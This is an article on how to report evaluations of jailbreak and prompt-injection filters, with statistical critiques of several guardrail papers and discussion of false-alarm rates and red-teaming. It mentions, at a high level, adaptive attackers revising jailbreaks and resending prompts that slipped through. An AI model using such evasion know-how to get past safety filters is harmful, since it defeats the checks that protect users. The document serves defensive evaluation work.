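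Much of the advice is still sound for filters. Evaluators should record the exact model version, provider and settings, choose the number of test items with a power analysis where possible, report uncertainty, and check an automatic judge against human labels. Under preregistration, which the glossary describes as best practice, evaluators agree on the experiments and even draft the report before they start work on the model. Such a plan can serve some of the purposes of a medical trial registration if the team dates and publishes it.

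The network recommends that evaluators adjust their methods on one set of items and report results only from another, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With 60 harmful prompts, that split would leave only 12 to 18 for the final evaluation, and even a perfect score on 18 shows only that the catch rate is at least about 85%. The network notes in a footnote that these percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more. A filter team can usually keep all its harmful prompts for the final evaluation by setting its threshold on harmless traffic alone.

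NIST's later drafts don't fill the gap. In August 2026 NIST published AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organizations that want to build their own assessments. This is closer to what a filter team does, but the framework covers AI systems of every kind. The newest draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November, deals with uplift, the extra ability people gain from using a model. For now, the medical lists are more specific about blind labels, the range of cases and unclear results, and the AI documents are better on versions, settings and separate tuning data, so a filter team can use both.

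### Patients don't adapt to the test

One objection to applying medical reporting standards here is that people who write jailbreaks, unlike diseases, try to evade detection. They share what works, and they may revise a failed attack until it succeeds. On this view, even a carefully reported catch rate describes prompts that attackers start to replace as soon as the filter goes live.

The objection is right about determined attackers, and no reporting standard resolves it. It applies much less to false alarms. The nurse who asks about a fatal dose isn't trying to trigger the filter. Her questions may change over the years, as patients do, but not in response to the filter. Medicine's methods for sampling, blinding and calculating intervals therefore apply to the false-alarm rate almost unchanged.

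Many harmful prompts also come from people who aren't adapting to the filter. Someone in a suicidal crisis isn't probing for weaknesses, and a bored teenager may paste in a jailbreak from a forum and give up when it fails. For these users, the catch rate on well-chosen prompts reasonably forecasts how well the filter will do, provided the report gives the test date and the team repeats the test now and then.

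The test still gives a rough upper limit on how well the filter will do against people who adapt. An attacker who obtains the test prompts can resend the three that got through. A filter that catches 95% of old prompts is therefore unlikely to do better against a capable attacker and may do far worse, so a bad result is more trustworthy than a good one.

A team that wants to make a claim about adaptive attackers has to let people attack the filter, then report how many took part, how skilled they were, how long they worked, how many queries they sent, what they knew about the filter, whether they could see its verdicts, and what counted as success. For example, the report might say, "Five experienced testers, each with 40 hours and access to the filter's verdicts, found two methods that worked on most of our target questions." The team shouldn't calculate a catch rate from this result, because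 it doesn't support one.

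## How guardrail and jailbreak-defense papers report their tests

Papers on language models often leave out the statistics a reader needs to judge a result. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) is a systematic review, by 29 experts, of 445 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences that introduce language-model benchmarks. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. The review covers benchmarks for every kind of ability, so this figure is not an estimate for papers on safety filters.

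The seven papers below illustrate how researchers report filter tests. They aren't a random sample, so they shouldn't be used to estimate percentages for the whole field. Five present filters. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) combines three small neural networks that detect jailbreaks and injected instructions. The other four are the Taiwanese filter by Chu and colleagues, the Russian and English one by Oblakov and colleagues, the Gemini probes by Kramár and colleagues, and the newer Constitutional Classifiers by Cunningham and colleagues. Young compares ten filters that others built. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audit the filter they built for this protocol, a standard that lets language models call outside tools.

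| Paper | Harmful / harmless test examples | Intervals | Threshold | Who labeled | Base rate discussed | Training overlap checked | Two-by-two counts recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neves and colleagues | 20 / 30 (inferred) and 100 / 100 | None | Tuned on the test prompts | A language model wrote one set; the other is a public benchmark | No | Admits a partial leak in the first set | Yes, with contradictions |
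| Chu and colleagues | 133 / 532 | None | Filter's own safe or unsafe verdict | At least two people for harmful prompts; mostly automatic screening for harmless ones | Yes, but the test uses 20% | Separate test split | Yes |
| Oblakov and colleagues | 3,162 / 8,717 in the main development set; 241 / 71 in the reserved set | Reserved set and two comparison sets | Fixed at 0.5 | Independent labels for the reserved replies | Only as advice to test on one's own traffic | Yes | Yes |
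| Kramár and colleagues | About 18,500 / 34,200 (partly inferred) | Overall error only | Set on validation data | Security experts for the short cyber prompts | As a reason to weight false alarms heavily | Yes | For most sets |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 7,000 attack exchanges / size not given | None | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | Language models with a scoring guide | No, but measures refusals in live traffic | Excludes attackers whose work entered training | No |
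| Young | 935 / 510 | Overall accuracy | Each filter's own verdict | Experts for the 145 new prompts | No | Compares public and new prompts | Approximately |
| Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş | 3,479 / 1,521 | Yes, including grouped ones | Tuned on the same corpus | Mostly the source collections | Not in the main results | Yes | Yes, for every example |

The papers with the smallest test sets don't report confidence intervals, although small test sets need them most. The papers differ even more in how they chose their thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on separate data, while Neves and colleagues looked for the best one on the test prompts. NVIDIA did much the same with its 50 attacks for NeMo Guardrails. In most rows, though, a reader can work out the four counts and use them to calculate the missing intervals.

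### The test sets that papers inherit

Many filter papers take some of their prompts from three older collections, which researchers built to test language models or attacks on them. Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023 to find models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound alarming, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024, with 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only. Chao and colleagues released JailbreakBench the same year. It has 100 harmful behaviors, some taken from earlier collections, and 100 harmless ones on matching topics.

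These sizes limit what a filter can prove, as the following one-sided 95% limits show.

| Collection | Miss rate still possible after a perfect score | False-alarm rate still possible after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| XSTest | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench, text only | 0.7% | No harmless prompts |

JailbreakBench divides its harmful behaviors into ten categories of ten, so a filter that catches every behavior in one category could still have a miss rate of up to 26% there. The harmless prompts in JailbreakBench and XSTest are deliberately borderline, so the share that a filter flags doesn't predict how much ordinary traffic it would flag.

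All three collections are still in use. Oblakov and colleagues score replies from HarmBench, and Young includes all 200 JailbreakBench prompts. Neves and colleagues use the same 200 as a "blind" test and describe them as previously unseen by every filter in the comparison. That is hard to guarantee because the collection has been public since early 2024, and Llama 3.1, one of the models they compare, came out later that year.

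JailbreakBench's harmful behaviors are also mostly plain requests, which attackers are supposed to disguise before sending. A filter that looks only for disguises or injected instructions could let most of them through and still work as intended. Whether these count as misses depends on what the filter is claimed to detect, so a paper that uses the collection should specify which kind of filter it is testing.

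### One false alarm against twenty-one

Chu and colleagues report that their filter, TWGuard, lowers the false-alarm rate by 94.9% compared with its strongest competitor, Qwen3Guard in its strict mode. They also report that TWGuard has a much higher catch rate than Llama Guard 3, the filter they built it from. They give no intervals, but readers can work out the counts from the percentages and error analysis.

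| Result | Count | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| TWGuard, catch rate | 125 of 133 | 88.6% to 96.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, catch rate | 75 of 133 | 47.9% to 64.5% |
| TWGuard, false-alarm rate | 1 of 532 | 0.03% to 1.1% |
| Qwen3Guard strict, false-alarm rate | 21 of 532 | 2.6% to 6.0% |

The results support both conclusions. The catch rates are far apart, and the difference in false alarms is statistically significant in a paired test, even though the paper doesn't say whether TWGuard's one false alarm is also among Qwen3Guard's 21. If it is, TWGuard is right on all 20 harmless prompts where the filters disagree. If it isn't, TWGuard is right on 21 of 22. In both cases, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.00001 or less. The size of the reduction in false alarms is less certain than 94.9% suggests. If the two counts were independent, its interval would run from about 70%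 to nearly 100%.

A second conclusion in the paper is weaker. Chu and colleagues trained two more versions of TWGuard on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, one with prompts generated by a language model and one without. They report that training on the natural mix reduced false alarms roughly fivefold compared with one version and nearly ninefold compared with the other, and they call false-alarm control the most practically meaningful difference among the versions.

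| Version | Catches among 133 | False alarms among 532 | Exact p against the main version's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix (the main version) | 125 | 1 | |
| Equal mix, with generated prompts | 128 | 5 | 0.13 or 0.22 |
| Equal mix, without generated prompts | 130 | 9 | 0.008 or 0.02 |

Each pair of p-values covers the two possibilities for the single false alarm, as before. The fivefold difference could easily be chance. The ninefold difference probably isn't, but the version without generated prompts also had about a fifteenth as much training data, so the mix may not be the cause. Both alternatives also caught slightly more harmful prompts, as would be expected if training mainly changed how readily the filter flags prompts.

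All these results come from a test that closely resembles the training data. A language model wrote nearly half of the harmful prompts, producing up to three candidates from each harmless original. Unless the team kept all variants of an original on the same side of the split, the filter may have trained on prompts very similar to those in its test. The automatic screening of the harmless prompts probably also reduced false alarms.

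TWGuard has a precision of 99.2% on a test in which a fifth of the prompts are harmful. If only about 0.23% of prompts were harmful, as in the chatbot logs, the same error rates would give a precision of 54%. Across the interval for the false-alarm rate alone, that precision could be anywhere from about 17% to 87%.

### An F1 score from fifty prompts

The GuardNet paper's headline result is an F1 score of 0.92 on 50 prompts written by a language model. Neves and colleagues don't say how many of these are harmful. But a discarded version of GuardNet has an F1 score of 0.7755 and a false-alarm rate of 33%, and only a test with 20 harmful and 30 harmless prompts fits both figures. The final version's exact score of 0.9231 then means that it caught 18 harmful prompts, missed two and flagged one harmless prompt. The Wilson interval for its catch rate runs from 70% to 97%.

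The best of GuardNet's three networks has an F1 score of 0.8718 on its own, which means 17 catches, three misses and two false alarms. The evidence from this set that combining the networks helps is therefore a difference of two prompts out of 50, and Neves and colleagues chose the best threshold for each version using the same 50 prompts. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the combined filter's F1 score is only 0.77. The paper also reports a 10% false-alarm rate for the final version, but no division of 50 prompts into harmful and harmless gives both that rate and an F1 of 0.9231, so the two figures probably come from different thresholds.

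Neves and colleagues call the 50 prompts a feasibility probe, say the set is too small for claims of statistical significance, and warn that tuning a threshold on a final test set gives overly optimistic results. For these reasons, they also test GuardNet on JailbreakBench, where its F1 score is 0.714. At that setting, it catches 85 of the 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 53 of the 100 harmless ones.

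A filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score of 0.667 on JailbreakBench, because it would catch all 100 harmful prompts and raise 100 false alarms:

2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 100 + 0) = 0.667

GuardNet's 0.714 is therefore only slightly better than the score of a filter with no skill. The paper ranks it above a larger filter, deepset-deberta, which scored 0.701, but the printed rates imply that GuardNet classified just one more of the 200 prompts correctly (132 versus 131).

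The evidence for GuardNet is stronger on AUC, where it scores 0.747 against the other filter's 0.650. By a standard approximation for two independent samples, the confidence interval for this difference is from just below zero to about 0.20. Both filters scored the same prompts, so a paired analysis would probably narrow the interval, and the advantage may well be real. That analysis requires the individual scores, which the paper doesn't report.

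Some scores in the ranking are also inconsistent with the stated method. Neves and colleagues say they chose the threshold that gave each model its highest F1 score. Every adjustable filter can be set to flag everything, which gives an F1 score of 0.667, so none should score lower. Yet the table lists protectai-v2 at 0.000 and another filter at 0.137. Those two scores must come from thresholds that weren't chosen this way.

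The paper treats the filter's 0.000 on JailbreakBench as evidence of memorization. The same filter had a perfect F1 score on the 50 generated prompts, which overlap with public data, but caught nothing in JailbreakBench. Memorization is possible, but an unsuitable threshold or a filter designed for another kind of prompt could produce the same result. The filter's AUC of 0.600 is poor, but above the 0.5 expected from chance.

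The table lists a catch rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 8% for Llama 3.1, which give an F1 score of 0.91, but the F1 score it lists is 0.807. If the two rates are right, Llama 3.1 should rank first instead of second. Anyone can find this error with simple arithmetic, because JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, so each percentage is also a count.

### Percentages that reveal their denominators

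With other test sizes, a reader can often work out the number of prompts from the reported percentages. Kramár and colleagues list 1,718 long harmful prompts in their test data. Their main results include miss rates of 1.73%, 4.76% and 6.06% on these prompts. None of these rates matches a whole number of misses out of 1,718, but they match 4, 11 and 14 misses out of 231. The same method suggests 431 short harmful prompts instead of the 918 listed, and 259 harmful conversations instead of 320.

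The paper partly explains this. Most of the requests behind the long prompts also appeared in the training data, so the researchers removed 1,711 of 2,147, leaving 436. Removing them was good practice, but the table of test sizes apparently still shows the earlier numbers. An interval calculated from 1,718 prompts would be less than half as wide as one calculated from 231.

The list of sizes omits the two sets of harmless prompts about cybersecurity, where false alarms are most likely. The published rates are consistent with 149 single prompts and 61 conversations. On the conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash raises 12 false alarms (20%, with a Wilson interval from 12% to 31%) and the probe that the researchers selected raises 7 (11%, from 6% to 22%). The probe may be better, but 61 conversations are too few to show it, because even if the probe was right every time the two disagreed, they would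 have disagreed on only five conversations, which gives an exact p-value of 0.06.

If the listed count of 33,132 ordinary harmless prompts is right, the selected probe's false-alarm rate of 0.7% on them has an interval from about 0.6% to 0.8%. The same row of results thus contains one rate known to within a tenth of a percentage point and another known only to within about eight points. Kramár and colleagues draw error bars for the overall score and caution readers about the apparent order of methods whose bars overlap, but they leave error bars out of the table of individual rates, where the uncertainty varies most.

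### When a verdict is neither yes nor no

An interval helps only if readers know what the paper counted as a flag. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş first posted a paper on their filter, CASCADE, in April 2026. In the later version, they check the result for each of 5,000 texts and correct several of their earlier claims. For instance, they had first reported one component's results as those of the whole system.

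They also compare how six other defenses for the same protocol report false alarms. Three report a usable rate, two report none, and one gives figures for its developers' attack tool instead of the defense. The three usable rates aren't comparable. One depends on the threshold, rising from 0.9% at the highlighted setting to 38.9% at the most permissive one. Another varies with the language model inside the system, and the third varies with which protections are switched on. Six systems can't represent the field, but Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that evaluations of jailbreak filters also frequently overlook false alarms and the computing power that filters need.

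CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person for review. A two-by-two table has no place for referrals, so someone has to choose whether to count them as allowed or blocked. The table below gives the results without the optional check by a language model.

| What counts as a flag | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block or refer | 3,297 of 3,479, or 94.8% | 178 of 1,521, or 11.7% |
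| Block only | 28 of 3,479, or 0.8% | 23 of 1,521, or 1.5% |

A careless paper could combine the 94.8% from the first row with the 1.5% from the second. The system referred 68.5% of all texts to a person, which is the main practical fact, but neither row shows it. Adding the language model turned 1,492 referrals into blocks without changing the first row.

The individual records also show what produced the second row. All 23 harmless texts that the system blocked had triggered a component meant to check the model's answers. The system had no answers to check in this test, so it ran the component on the beginning of each input, where words such as "password" set it off. The 1.5% therefore mostly reflects a misapplied component, which readers could not have learned from a summary table.

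Other filters have the same problem in milder forms. Qwen3Guard labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. Chu and colleagues found that counting controversial texts as flagged tripled Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate, so a paper that compares its filter with Qwen3Guard needs to state whether it counted them that way.

In Young's study, the third outcome is an answer that the software couldn't read. According to the results table, one filter, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, judged 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly, which suggests a miss rate of about 50%. But according to the error analysis, it let through only 12.5%. The other 38% or so probably got answers with no clear verdict, including some in which the filter started to answer the user. As with a timeout, the miss rate in use depends on whether the product blocks or allows these prompts.

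### What an audit adds to an interval

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report a Wilson interval of 10.2% to 13.4% for the filter's 11.7% false-alarm rate. They also trace which texts derive from the same original and resample whole families of related texts, which widens the interval to 9.6% to 13.9%. The ratio of the widths implies that the 1,521 harmless texts provide about as much information as 860 independent ones. For a simpler, rules-only filter, the equivalent is only about 500, because its errors cluster more within families. The correction for related prompts therefore differs between filters, even on the same test set.

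The researchers found a larger problem that neither interval covers. About two thirds of the 5,000 texts consist of a passage inside one of five standard wrappers, and the wrapper alone reveals the label. On the same harmless passages, the false-alarm rate was 3.2% with a wrapper and 21.2% without. On harmful passages, the catch rate was 98.0% with a wrapper and 86.0% without. The mix of wrapped and bare texts affects the headline rates much more than random sampling does.

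The public release includes the corpus, the verdict on every text and the scripts that recompute the results. Few small teams will need an audit on this scale, but a file with one line per prompt takes little work to produce. Each line should give the prompt's identifier, source, label and verdict, and the score that determined the verdict. CASCADE logged the score from one component but made its decisions on a combined score, so even its developers couldn't check the threshold afterwards.

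NVIDIA's garak, an open-source program that probes language models for weaknesses, uses classifiers called detectors to decide whether a probe succeeded. It publishes the detectors' measured performance with confidence intervals, so users can see how much the detectors' mistakes might affect a result.

### The same filter, scored twice

A filter's score can also change with the software that runs the test. Oblakov and colleagues scored their filter on the same 945 replies with two different evaluation programs. The first gave an F1 score of 0.756 and the second 0.671. Only 61 of the replies are harmful, so 15 more false alarms and one more miss were enough to cause the drop. On a larger set of altered requests, the two programs agreed to within a point.

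Differences between research teams can be larger. To show that TWGuard hadn't lost its general ability, Chu and colleagues tested it on ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot prompts, and got an F1 score of 0.645. They compared this with a score of 0.538 for Llama Guard 3, which they took from the Qwen3Guard report. Oblakov and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat themselves and got 0.299. Both values could be right, because the teams may have used different instructions, labels or parts of the dataset. But the two Llama Guard 3 scores differ by 0.24, more than twice the improvement that Chu and colleagues report over that filter. The comparison would be convincing only if the same program had scored both filters.

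Oblakov and colleagues ran all the filters in their comparison themselves. They rank 35 of them by a combined score over 19 groups of tests, and their own filter comes third with 0.743, behind 0.764 and 0.755. They state that they give no intervals for the differences in score or for the ranking. HiveTrace likewise says that its public leaderboard gives neither intervals nor sample sizes, so readers can't calculate the intervals themselves.

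In this case, the choice of tests matters at least as much as the missing confidence intervals. Three of the 19 groups are the developers' own data, which they had used while building the filter. Without those groups, two more filters rank above it. One of the smallest cells in the comparison has 16 examples, and one false-alarm rate comes from 26 harmless replies in a set of 999, so a set's total size is a poor guide to the precision of each rate.

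Their reserved set shows how useful intervals are when papers report them. The filter's false-alarm rate on harmless replies in that set has a Wilson interval of 45% to 67%, compared with 3% to 6% on the main development set. Although the reserved set has only 71 harmless replies, the two intervals are too far apart for chance to be a plausible explanation.

### When a missing interval is excusable

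One reasonable objection developers can make to reporting confidence intervals everywhere is that large test sets leave little sampling error. For example, an interval for the Gemini probes' false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts wouldn't change what a reader does. But the same paper also reports results for a category with only 61 examples, where the sampling error is large enough to need an interval.

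A large test set can also come from a small number of original requests. Kramár and colleagues test on 17,108 jailbreak prompts, which they made by applying a list of known alterations to their short harmful prompts. The selected probe misses 2.4% of them. If the prompts are treated as independent, the interval runs from 2.2% to 2.6%. If they derive from 431 requests and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 1,400 independent prompts, and the interval runs from 1.7% to 3.4%. It would be wider still if the probe's misses also cluster by type of alteration.

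A narrow confidence interval doesn't protect against bias either. Oblakov and colleagues' filter misses 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, which gives an interval of 0.04% to 0.23% for its miss rate. But the test set overlaps with the filter's training data, which is a much better reason to doubt the result than sampling error.

Red-teaming also doesn't need an interval around a catch rate when the aim is to find out whether an attack is possible. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to know whether skilled people could find one strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole set of dangerous questions, and a single success is enough to show that they can. Intervals do matter when comparing how often attackers succeeded against different systems, and there they are wide because the successes are few.

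Cunningham and colleagues also compare filters and probe designs on about 7,000 exchanges recorded in earlier red-teaming, and their best probe lets through about 1.4% of them. If all 7,000 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 1.1% to 1.7%. But each attacker contributes many similar attempts. Suppose 100 attackers each supplied 70 exchanges, with a correlation of 0.1 between exchanges by the same person. The interval would then be 0.8% to 2.4%, which could be too wide to tell similar designs apart. Reporting the number of attackers and an interval from a bootstrap that resamples attackers would show how uncertain the 1.4% is.

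Companies also say that production data are confidential. Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish users' messages, and similar concerns apply to harmful prompts that others could misuse, but it is a weaker reason to withhold counts. Young keeps the detailed attack templates private but gives the number of prompts in each category, and Oblakov and colleagues keep their evaluation sets internal but publish detailed results.

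Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many queries lie behind the 0.05% refusal rate of the newer Constitutional Classifiers. Sampling error is probably negligible. With a million queries, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.046% to 0.055%, and a company that doesn't want to reveal its exact traffic could write "more than a million". Readers would learn more from knowing how many refusals in a random sample were mistakes. The company could publish that figure and its interval without releasing any conversations.
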